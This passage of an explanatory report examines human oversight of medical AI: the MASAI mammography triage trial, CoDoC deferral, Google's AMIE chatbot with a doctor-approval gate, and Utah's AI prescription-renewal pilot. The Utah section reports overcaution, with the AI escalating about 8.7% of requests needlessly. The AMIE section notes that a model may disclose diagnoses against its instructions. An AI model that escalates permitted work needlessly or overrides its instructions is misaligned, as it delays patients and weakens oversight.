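| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screening rounds | 82 | 93 |

Detection rose by 29% and readings fell by 44%, but there were seven more false alarms. Most of the extra cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Some were in situ cancers (68 against 45), which have not invaded the surrounding tissue and may never do so. Treating a woman for one of these can do her more harm than good. Each group had three low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless.

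Dividing the scans can't explain the rise in detection by itself, since using fewer readers doesn't normally find more cancer. The marks on the images probably helped, and the visible scores may have too. Lång and colleagues wanted radiologists who saw the scores to be slower to dismiss a faint shadow when cancer was common among the scans they were reading, and to raise fewer false alarms when it was rare. MASAI had no group with the routing but not the marks, so it gives a hospital that copies only the routing no grounds to expect 29% more cancers to be found.

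There is decent evidence that the readers used their own judgement on high-risk scans. Hernström and colleagues report that readers recalled only 38.9% of the women with the extra-high-risk flag, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Among the first 80,000 women, 136 of the 189 recalled from that group had cancer. It is harder to know how closely readers looked at scans labelled 2, and the experiments in a later section show that radiologists sometimes make mistakes by following software. Readers still recalled 1.2% of the women whose scans had one reader.

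Averages can hide a type of case that the software handles badly. Screening found fewer invasive lobular cancers in the AI group than in the control group (31 against 40), the only common type for which detection didn't rise. With numbers this small, the gap could be chance. The software might also have given these cancers low scores, since they can be subtle on a mammogram, but an earlier study that Hernström and colleagues cite doesn't support that explanation.

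### What happened to the women whom screening cleared

A recalled woman has more tests, so within weeks the programme knows whether the alarm was false. A woman with a clear result has no follow-up tests, so if her scan showed a tumour but the software scored it 3 and the single reader passed it, the screening records won't show the miss. The 29% rise in detection doesn't show whether such misses have increased, because a programme can find more cancers in scans scored 10 while missing more in scans with lower scores.

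Interval cancers offer a way around this problem. These are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled round, often because the woman has found a lump. The diagnosis doesn't depend on the software or the radiologist, and the cancer registry links it to her earlier scan. Unlike the lender in the previous section, who never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid, a screening programme eventually learns about some of the women it wrongly reassured.

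MASAI's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. Its designers judged that, given the saving in readings, the new method would be acceptable if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in that rate. On the final counts, a 20% rise would have meant about 19 more women with an interval cancer in exchange for 48,444 fewer readings, or about 2,600 fewer readings for each additional woman.

The number of interval cancers fell from 93 to 82. Lund University puts the fall at 12% overall and 27% for the more aggressive subtypes. The trial therefore met its test, but it didn't establish that AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, describes the 12% fall as not significant, and the trial's researchers, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), say the trial was not powered to show superiority.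 A rough calculation from the two counts gives a 95% range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, with the upper end only just inside the margin.

The evidence for an actual improvement is stronger when the two kinds of cancer are counted together. Screening found 338 of 420 known cancers (80.5%) in the AI group and 262 of 355 (73.8%) in the control group, a difference the position paper reports as significant. Unlike the interval count, however, this measure rises when screening finds cancers that would never have caused trouble.

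Interval cancers are an imperfect test of how low-risk scans were handled. Some tumours only become visible between two scans, so no reader could have caught them. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only 20–30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous scan. Slow-growing tumours aren't counted if they cause no symptoms before the next screening round. The 82 cases also include women whose scans scored 10 and whom two radiologists cleared.

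Researchers in the Norwegian study ran software with the same 1-to-10 scale over old scans. It gave a score of 10 to 92.7% of the cancers detected at screening but only 40% of the interval cancers. If MASAI's interval cancers were scored similarly, about 49 of the 82 came from scans with a single reader. The software is much better at ranking the cancers that radiologists already find than the ones they miss, so a test on screen-detected cancers alone will overstate its performance.

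The other drawback is delay. The last women had their scans in December 2022, and the interval results came out in early 2026.

### Other clinics, other software

MASAI took place under favourable conditions. One unit in Malmö read all the scans, and the trial used one make of X-ray machine and one version of the software. Fourteen of the unit's 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two could read scans alone. Lång and colleagues think this experience requirement will probably need revising elsewhere. The trial did not test less experienced radiologists reading alone the scans that the software labelled low risk.

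The effect of a cut-off also depends on the population screened. In the trial's control group, radiologists recalled 1.9% of women and found 5.0 cancers per 1,000. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a study of a different system in north-east Scotland, reports that ordinary reading recalled a little over 4% of women and found about 10 cancers per 1,000. The UK invites women aged 50 to 71 every three years, while Sweden starts at 40 and invites them every 18 months to two years. A cancer missed in the UK has longer to grow before the next screening, so errors at the same cut-off would do more harm there.

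The Scottish study also shows how ordinary the failures can be. An old coding error logged staff out after 30 minutes of inactivity, so the scans of 4,992 women, 29% of the total, never reached the AI. The software excluded another 10% because they fell outside its criteria. Radiologists were reading every scan anyway, so the missing AI readings made little difference to the women.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, pooled MASAI with a Swedish trial that replaced one of two radiologists with AI and a Korean trial in which AI assisted a single reader. The pooled estimate was 13% more cancers detected with AI, with a range from 17% fewer to 55% more. The review advises against using this estimate because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

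The results may also change over time. Some of the extra cancers in MASAI may have been found because a more sensitive method was being used for the first time. If so, the gain will shrink in later rounds. Lång and colleagues also warn that good results could make radiologists rely on the software too much. Their answer to software updates is to keep the trial's scans and run each new version on these images, whose outcomes are already known, though this checks only the software and not the radiologists' reading.

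### Clearing scans with no reader

The first table gives an obvious reason to go further and let the software clear low-scoring scans. If it had cleared every scan scoring 7 or less, the first 40,000 women would have needed about 30,000 fewer readings, roughly two-thirds of the remaining work, and six of the 244 cancers found (2.5%) would have been missed. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, report that in a Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms, sending only the high-risk scans to a radiologist would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening found. Both estimates come from scans that people had already read.

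AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested the idea prospectively. Under its AI strategy, radiologists read only about a third of scans. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the strategy detected 15% more cancers than standard reading and raised recalls by nearly 15%. The strategy could therefore miss some cancers in the unread scans and still detect more overall. The extra recalls are a drawback, and the proportional increase was larger than in MASAI.

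But *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, an account by the manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, explains that all 31,301 women's scans in AITIC also went through standard double reading, so no woman's result was left to the software alone. This design is good for counting the cancers that the software would have cleared and a radiologist caught, but less good for comparing safety through interval cancers, as MASAI did. If either method can trigger a recall, an interval cancer is one that both missed, so it can't show which method is safer.

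Removing the last reader can also mean that the clinic overlooks symptoms that women report, which a count of missed cancers does not measure. Among single-read scans in MASAI's first 80,000 women, 114 of the 440 recalls were for symptoms the women had reported themselves, such as a lump. Software that scores only the image would have cleared some of these women unless the clinic had another way to pick up their symptoms.

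The remaining reader, who reads every scan, might also notice within weeks if an update or a new X-ray machine made the software score tumours too low. Without that reader, the first sign could be a rise in interval cancers a year or more later. Spot checks would hardly help, because at the rate in the first table, a radiologist who read 1,000 cleared scans at random would have an 82% chance of finding no cancer.

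Supporters can fairly reply that 102 hours of reading to find one cancer is a poor use of a scarce specialist, who could spend the time on biopsies or on the women with high scores. Whether leaving the scans unread does more harm than reading them depends on what the programme does with the hours, which AITIC and MASAI didn't measure. Lång and colleagues also object that the law on AI as the only reader is uncertain, while keeping the final decision with a radiologist meets established legal requirements.

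Programmes that use AI to route scans have tended to keep at least one human reader. Denmark's Capital Region has used AI to choose between single and double reading since November 2021, according to the Radiological Society of North America's release *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. Lund University says many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening. In England, a £10 million trial called EDITH started in November 2026 and is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Zhang's report says that at least one radiologist will still read every scan, and that success might let some scans go to one reader instead of two. Even a very good result from EDITH would therefore leave open whether some scans could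 go without a human reader.

### CoDoC: comparing the software with the clinicians

A single cut-off ignores how accurate the radiologists are at each score. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) proposed a rule that accounts for this. Its system, CoDoC, is a form of learning to defer. CoDoC estimates whether the AI model or the clinicians were more often right in each range of model scores, using past cases that record the model's score, the clinicians' opinion and whether the patient turned out to have the disease. For a new patient, it uses only the model's score, not the image, to decide whether to accept the model's opinion or hand the case to the clinicians. The model does not need to be retrained.

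Suppose the model is wrong on 8% of scans with middling scores and the radiologists on 5%, while on scans with very low scores the model is wrong 0.1% of the time and the radiologists 0.3%. CoDoC would send the middling scans to the radiologists and let the model decide the very low ones. It could also let the model decide the very high ones if the model were more accurate than the radiologists there, whereas in MASAI two radiologists read those scans.

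On old UK screening data, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading, missed cancers at the same rate, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. The workload fell because CoDoC accepted the model's result for some scans without a human reader, an early version of the design that AITIC later tried.

The CoDoC data were retrospective, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as hypothetical. The radiologists in those records had read the full set of scans, most of them normal. Under CoDoC, they would see only the cases the rule sent them, and would know this, so they might read differently. MASAI had finished enrolling before the CoDoC paper appeared. Both MASAI and AITIC sorted scans by the software's risk score instead of fitting a rule to the local radiologists' record.

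A fixed cut-off is cruder than CoDoC but easier to maintain. To refit CoDoC properly after a software update or a large change of staff, a clinic would need to know which of the cleared women later developed interval cancers, and that takes two or three years.

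## Google's AMIE: holding back a diagnosis until a doctor approves it

In the MASAI trial, a risk score determined how many radiologists read a scan. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) in which the content of an output determines whether a doctor must review it before the patient sees it.

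AMIE interviews the patient but may not give "individualized medical advice". Vedadi and colleagues define this as a diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or test results, or a recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a medicine, a test, a referral or a lifestyle change. All of AMIE's questions go directly to the patient, but a doctor reads the interview later and decides what to tell the patient.

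A doctor must approve AMIE's diagnoses because diagnosis and treatment are regulated activities that a licensed professional has to answer for. The rule doesn't depend on measured accuracy, so it would still apply if AMIE were right 99% of the time.

### From the interview to the doctor's screen

Suppose a man tells AMIE that he has a pain under his ribs. The dialogue program first asks about the pain, his past illnesses, his medicines and his family, and updates a summary of the case before each reply. Once it has enough information for an initial list of possible diagnoses, or reaches a limit on the number of turns, it asks questions that help distinguish between them, such as whether the pain gets worse after a fatty meal. Finally, it repeats its summary to him, invites corrections and questions, and tells him that a doctor will receive the transcript.

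AMIE has a list of likely diagnoses well before the conversation ends, and a worried patient may ask for it. Vedadi and colleagues don't think instructing the model to withhold it is enough, because a model trained to be helpful may reveal it anyway. A separate guardrail program checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain advice. It is limited to three rewrites per turn so that the chat doesn't stall. When one patient actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, AMIE acknowledged the worry and replied that it couldn't provide a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities.

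After the chat, another program writes a SOAP note, a standard format doctors use to hand over cases. The note covers what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), the likely diagnoses with reasons (assessment), and the next steps (plan). The program writes the sections in that order so that it bases the diagnosis on facts it has already organised. It then drafts a message to the patient in plain language.

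The reviewing doctor sees the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side, on a screen that Google designed with ten practising doctors. She can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or choose a standard one that arranges a follow-up consultation. This is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because the patient receives no advice until she acts.

The reviewing doctor doesn't have to be free when the patient is. Vedadi and colleagues contrast this with Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, where a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes. A service like that can run only as many conversations as its doctors can follow. But reviewing later makes the patient wait, and a simulation with actors can't measure how the wait affects a person in pain.

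### Sixty simulated consultations

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system on 60 invented cases, only half of which involved conditions that British guidance expects physician associates to handle independently. Patient actors played each case once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with either a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant. The human clinicians interviewed patients by text under the same ban on advice, and wrote their own notes and draft messages.

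Twenty more experienced doctors then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview. They were told to act as if they would be responsible for what happened to the patient. Another 19 doctors rated the results.

| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews that kept to the ban on advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Listed warning signs asked about | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
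| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Expected next steps included in the plan | 38.5% | 34.1% | 32.9% |
| Message sent, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

An automatic grader produced the figures for diagnoses and plans. It runs on the same Gemini model as AMIE, so it might favour AMIE's wording. The doctors who rated the cases also preferred AMIE's diagnoses and plans, so the ranking doesn't depend only on the grader. The plans were weak in every group. AMIE did best at recommending tests, while the nurse practitioners and physician assistants were better at recommending follow-up.

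Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the table as a ranking of clinicians. Medical students often learn to tie their questions to a diagnosis, and doctors in independent practice usually tell patients what they think. In this study, the clinicians had to withhold their diagnoses in typed conversations, with no training in how to do so, while AMIE's designers had built it for this task. The gap between 81.7% and 53.3% is therefore poor evidence that AMIE would diagnose better than a young doctor in an ordinary clinic. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employs all its authors.

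### A boundary that depends on a definition

AMIE's 90% in the table means that raters found possible advice in six of its 60 interviews. They judged none of the six to be definite breaches, but found nine definite breaches among the early-career doctors and three among the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. In one borderline case, AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. An early-career doctor clearly broke the rule by telling a pregnant patient on epilepsy medicine that blood tests were on the way, before the reviewer had approved them.

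A content rule depends on people agreeing about what counts as advice, but it doesn't need a calibrated score. Only one person rated each interview for compliance, but when three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 older AMIE conversations, they agreed on 80% of the turns.

The guardrail program can misclassify turns. It matched the students' labels on about 96% of them, but that figure may be too high because Google had tuned the program's instructions on the same conversations. Those conversations averaged 13 turns. If errors fell at random, a program with 96% accuracy would misjudge at least one turn in about 41% of such conversations. Actual breaches were much rarer, partly because many of the mistakes would be false alarms, which cause only a needless rewrite, and partly because the dialogue program has its own instruction to avoid advice.

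Emergencies are a harder problem for the definition. Read literally, it covers telling a man with crushing chest pain to go to hospital now, advice that should not wait for review. A clinic that adopted the rule would need an exception for emergencies and a test for what counts as urgent. In interviews afterwards, the reviewers also asked for ways to phone the patient, order tests or call an ambulance, because the screen offered only a message or a follow-up.

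The rule also doesn't help when AMIE fails to ask a question. A reviewer can correct a bad diagnosis, but she can't see information that was never collected, and AMIE left out about a third of the warning signs on the examiners' lists. Vedadi and colleagues point out that a good clinician wouldn't ask about all of them either. Still, if a missing one matters, the reviewer has to notice the gap and arrange a follow-up.

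### How much doctor time it saves

Reviewing an AMIE case took doctors about 60% of the time that a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, a saving of about 40%. Reviewers declined to send AMIE's message in four of the 60 cases. If each of those patients then needed a full consultation, the average doctor time per case would rise to about 67% of that for a full consultation, reducing the saving to about a third.

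The comparison is between two separate studies, and its baseline is a typed consultation, which may well take longer than a spoken one. So a clinic that sees patients in person can't assume it would save a third of its doctors' time.

AMIE's cases also took slightly longer to review than the human clinicians', probably because its notes were much longer. In interviews, seven reviewers said the editing was mentally demanding. They were often writing for the patient, the next clinician and the billing department at once.

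### Whether the doctors' edits improved the drafts

The safeguard depends on doctors improving the drafts they review. Vedadi and colleagues could check directly whether they did, because the independent raters saw each case before and after the edits.

The reviewers saw a clinically significant reason to edit half of AMIE's plans, and thought only 55% of its messages to patients needed no such edit. But their edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in just four of the 60 cases and worsened them in 13. The same reviewers improved the early-career doctors' diagnoses in 12 cases and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in ten. Their edits to AMIE's plans tended to make the recommended tests worse and the follow-up better. Overall, the edits did not improve the diagnoses or plans by a statistically significant amount, and in 43.3% of cases the raters thought the reviewer had not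 edited the message to the patient appropriately.

By the rule set out earlier, a review is worthwhile only if the reviewer makes fewer mistakes than the machine on the cases she receives. On diagnosis alone, these reviewers' edits took time and left the drafts no better and, if anything, slightly worse. Automation bias, which a later section covers, doesn't explain this well, because the doctors changed a great deal.

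The review may still be useful. A strong draft has more room to get worse than to get better, and Vedadi and colleagues suggest that regression towards the mean may explain part of the pattern. Many edits only shortened AMIE's notes, for example by deleting its reasons for a diagnosis, and a rater could mark that down even though it would make no difference to the patient. The reviewers also had no training in the task. They didn't know which tests or services their imaginary clinic could offer, so they and the raters may have had different clinics in mind.

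The best evidence that the reviewers help is that they consistently corrected invented or misremembered details, as Vedadi and colleagues report. These errors appeared in AMIE's notes about as often as in the human clinicians' notes. In one case, AMIE left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then used the absence of that pain to argue against an inflamed gallbladder. The scores for diagnosis and planning may not reflect such corrections.

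Sixty cases are also too few to show whether review prevents rare, dangerous mistakes. If one in a hundred AMIE drafts contained such a mistake, there would be a 55% chance of seeing none in a sample this size. The study therefore gives decent support for review as a way to keep a licensed doctor accountable for the advice, but very little support for the idea that review improves the advice.

### Real patients in Boston

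Google's study with real patients used a different arrangement. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment at a primary care clinic in Boston. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026 (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*).

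This version of AMIE did tell patients what they might have, presenting the diagnoses as possibilities to discuss with their doctor. If a patient asked, it could suggest next steps to raise at the appointment. It also drew up a full management plan, but the researchers did not show it to patients or doctors.

In place of the approval step, a doctor watched every chat live over a video call with a shared screen. She had to step in if she saw an immediate risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the chat, potential clinical harm, or a request to stop. As soon as the chat ended, she talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes. A different clinician received the transcript and a summary before seeing the patient at the appointment.

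No supervisor stopped a chat. Brodeur and colleagues count three conversations in which a supervisor added something: one to rule out an emergency, one to explain when to seek emergency care, and one to correct AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the *Lancet* version, reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

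With no stops in 100 chats, the true stop rate could still be as high as about 3%. Halfway through, the researchers replaced the underlying model with a faster one because replies had become slow. Each model therefore handled only about 50 chats, so the true rate for either one alone could be as high as nearly 6%.

The patients were also a fairly low-risk group. The clinic's staff had already excluded anyone who needed emergency care, and the study left out pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. Two such patients were included anyway because they had booked for one reason but wanted to discuss another. Only their conversations with AMIE revealed that one case concerned pregnancy and the other mental health. A service that sorts patients by the reason they give when booking should expect to miss some cases like these.

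AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who went on to their appointment, and its first choice was right for 55. Three doctors determined the final diagnosis from the medical records eight weeks later, without seeing AMIE's answers. But for 52 patients, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, and the clinician who made it may have read AMIE's list beforehand, so the accuracy figures could be somewhat too high.

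In a survey about the appointment, 16 of 60 clinicians reported that they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary. In the guardrailed system, a patient gets no diagnosis if the doctor doesn't open the case. In Boston, however, the patient already had a list of possible diagnoses, and the clinician might not know what was on it. The supervisor's talk with the patient reduced this risk, but a clinic that dropped live supervision would lose that protection.

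Clinicians who had read the material rated it helpful for preparing in 33 of 44 surveys. Some supervisors worried that doctors might settle too early on a diagnosis AMIE had suggested.

The study also gives a practical reason to hold back outputs by content, such as all diagnoses or all treatment plans, rather than by the model's confidence. Brodeur and colleagues extracted the probabilities that AMIE assigned to each diagnosis as the chats went on. Its confidence rose, but higher confidence didn't go with greater accuracy, so in this sample a confidence threshold would have been a poor way to choose which diagnoses to release.

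Some evidence supports being stricter about treatment than about diagnosis. Doctors who compared unlabelled plans found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness between AMIE's and the clinicians', but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value. The clinicians had examined the patients and could see their records, while AMIE could do neither. Google reports that a separate version of AMIE, built for managing disease over time, matched 21 primary care doctors in overall management reasoning in a blinded study with patient actors. That version has not been compared with clinicians treating real patients.

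Brodeur and colleagues describe their supervision as resource-intensive, and it took two clinicians' time for each patient where ordinary care takes one. The guardrailed version was meant to avoid the extra clinician time, but the Boston study didn't test it. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients did better or worse than they would have without AMIE. Google has since launched a randomised study of AI in virtual care across the United States with the healthcare company Included Health. Google Research describes the study in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*.

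## Utah: prescription renewals by AI with review that shrinks in stages

Utah is testing a trust boundary that can move, whereas a doctor has to approve AMIE's diagnoses however accurate they become. In January 2026 Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot, began using AI to renew prescriptions for people in the state. At first, doctors approve every renewal. If the results are good enough, doctors will check renewals only after the pharmacy has received them, and later check only a sample.

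State law normally reserves prescription renewals for licensed professionals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend a state rule for one company if the relevant regulator agrees, and it did so here. Federal law doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

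### What the AI may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms and, despite its title, carries signatures from October 2025. The AI may renew an existing prescription from a licensed clinician for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

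The attached list has 192 entries. Most are common medicines such as lisinopril for high blood pressure, metformin for diabetes and sertraline for depression. It also includes vitamin D and melatonin, as well as apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company left out injectable drugs for safety. The state and the company have since removed butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

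Doctronic argues for starting with renewals because they are frequent and mostly routine, and doctors often approve them without any contact with the patient. It also notes in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. Its evidence that the AI was ready is weaker. In a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or chat, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. But Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, and consultations about new complaints are a poor test of whether an AI will notice that a patient on a long-term drug is overdue for a blood test.

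### From a photo of the bottle to the pharmacy

Suppose a woman is running out of lisinopril. Under the agreement, she creates a free account, proves her identity through an outside service and photographs the label on her pill bottle. The software matches the name on the label to hers and reads the drug and dose. It then checks Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, for more recent records. If her doctor has changed the dose since the label was printed, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

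The AI then asks what she takes the drug for, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects. It also asks about her other medicines and supplements, her allergies, any recent illness, and whether she has had the lab tests the drug requires. It then applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates it.

The AI must escalate when a case falls outside the guidelines, when information conflicts, when the patient's condition suggests that the drug may be causing a problem, or when the case's complexity exceeds a preset safety threshold. The agreement gives no values for that threshold, so no one could predict from the text how often the AI would escalate.

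If the software can't read the label or match the name, it doesn't send the case to a doctor. Instead, the patient gets a message that the software can't help and an email address for technical support. This is a reasonable defence against fraud, but it does little for someone who has a smudged label and is almost out of pills.

Patients must be told at the start that they are dealing with an AI, and they can ask for a human reviewer at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send any renewal to a Doctronic doctor. This option matters more once doctors stop approving renewals in advance, because the pharmacist is then the only professional who sees the renewal before the patient takes the drug. A comment in Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, which the AI can't do. The agreement doesn't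 require pharmacists to check it.

Every renewal also carries a doctor's name. Under the agreement, the state's licensing division won't take action against a doctor who is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. Patients keep their right to sue. In the AMIE study, review kept a licensed doctor answerable for the advice. In Utah's later phases, a doctor's name stays on the prescription even if no doctor has looked at it. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, has argued that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability when an error injures a patient, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, the state later listed clearer liability terms among its changes to the pilot.

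### What the number 250 counts

Published accounts differ on the size of the first two phases. Part 3 of Schedule B, the signed agreement's section on safety and testing, sets them out as follows.

| Phase | Who is covered | When doctors review | Share of renewals reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Before the pharmacy receives the renewal | All |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Afterwards | All |
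| Three | Everyone later | Monthly | 5–10% |

Escalated cases go to a doctor in all three phases. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, but in the signed text, sampling starts only in phase three.

The original rule counted 250 patients, whatever drugs they took. The number of prescriptions would have been higher, since Pavelle says many users come straight back to renew a second or third medicine. The state later changed the rule, which explains why some accounts count by type of drug. Under the new rule, described in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines moves to phase two once it reaches 250 prescriptions and the Office approves.

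The new rule is much better. Under the old one, if 2% of renewals were for drugs that prevent clots, doctors might have checked only about five of those before the AI began issuing them unreviewed. If the new rule's groups match the nine classes in the original drug list, doctors will now check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group moves to the next stage.

Schedule B sets no deadline for the reviews in phase two. A doctor who spots a dangerous combination of drugs the next morning can still phone the patient, but three weeks into a 90-day supply the harm may have happened. The Office's general policy is that pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule" and that a missed benchmark stops the advance. Schedule B lists what to measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but the signed text gives no figure that Doctronic's AI must reach.

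### The first five months

Utah published results for the first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as complications or a need for new lab work. Doctors then judged both groups. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages reported by Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget give roughly the following counts.

| What happened | Requests per 1,000 |
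|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first doctor agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, first doctor wanted more information, second doctor thought renewal appropriate | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither doctor thought renewal appropriate yet | 22 |
| AI escalated, doctor thought this right | 193 |
| AI escalated, doctor thought this overly cautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. The other 9%, about 6.5% of all requests, are the best available estimate of what would change in phase two, when these renewals would go straight to the pharmacy. In these cases the doctor typically wanted something like a laboratory result before deciding, so the AI's recommendation wasn't necessarily a mistake. When the AI and the doctors disagreed, Doctronic used a published scoring method to rate the possible harm, and it rated no case above "minor-to-moderate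 risk" in the pilot's early months.

The higher figure, 97%, is the share of recommendations that at least one of two doctors accepted. A second doctor reviewed a case only if the first had hesitated, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second doctors had reviewed every recommendation and hesitated over 9%, as the first doctors did, at least one doctor would have hesitated over 15% (9 + 9 − 3, because both hesitated over 3%). Both doctors would then have accepted 85%, with the same AI and equally careful doctors.

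The sample was also small. If it covered 250 requests, for example, 180 of them would have been recommendations to renew, and the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 86% to 94% due to chance alone. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, who had an interest in the pilot's success and had seen the AI's answer before giving theirs.

The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new medicine, or the AI failed to ask a necessary question, the doctor could agree with a wrong renewal. According to the state's slides, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is a sensible standard for judgement calls, but it can't reveal a mistake that the doctors and the AI all made because they lacked the same fact.

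### When the AI escalates too much

Doctors called 31% of the escalations overly cautious, or about 8.7% of all requests. In Utah, the doctors recorded whether the AI should have escalated each case they received. Few organisations could produce such a figure, because caseworkers normally decide an escalated case without recording whether it needed escalation.

An overcautious escalation takes up a doctor's time and makes the patient wait longer. A wrong renewal can do much more harm, so a rate of 8.7% isn't excessive in itself. Whether it is worth reducing depends on the weight each error has in the threshold formula, and neither the state nor Doctronic has published those weights. TechTarget quotes the Office as calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and reports that the Office isn't rushing to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare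 that the company could "tune the system" to approve more.

The state's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that its agreements give companies no incentive to escalate less. That is hard to reconcile with the economics, since each escalation takes up a company doctor's time.

Later phases will also produce much more evidence that the AI is too cautious than that it is too lenient. Doctors will still see every escalation, but in phase three they will see only 5–10% of the renewals that the AI approves. At 1,000 requests a month and the rates so far, they would find about 87 overcautious escalations each month but only one or two of the 22 renewals that both doctors would have held back. A company that adjusted its system in response to the cases its doctors saw would gradually make it approve more, even if everyone involved was honest.

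Tuning also weakens the earlier evidence. If Doctronic changes the AI after phase one so that it approves more requests, the 91% applies only to an older version. Schedule B provides for regular updates but doesn't require the count of reviewed cases to restart after each update. Mello warns about a related problem, "scope creep", in which vendors make large changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it got at first.

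### The medical board asks for a suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, learned of the pilot after it had started. In a letter of 20 April 2026, the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately, pending further discussion (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Its main argument was that a renewal is when someone should check the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and ask whether the drug still works. A patient who keeps renewing without that check can stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

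The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials answered that a licensed doctor was reviewing every decision, so the pilot was already operating at the normal standard of care. They noted that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it failed to meet safety benchmarks. They also objected that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting. They invited the board to examine the pilot's data and future proposals.

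The state's answer is a good one for phase one, because a suspension in April would mostly have removed a service in which doctors approved everything. It is a weaker answer to the board's main concern, because phase one is meant to prepare for phases in which no doctor approves the renewal first. The board's argument also has a weakness, because if doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, as Doctronic says, the AI's long list of questions may be more thorough than what many patients get now. Neither letter includes data on how ordinary renewals go wrong, and without it nobody can say which side is right about the comparison.

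Consumer and professional groups have sided with the board. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy organisation, wrote to the state in May that renewals need individual judgement and aren't a low-risk administrative task. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

### An adversarial test and a missing record

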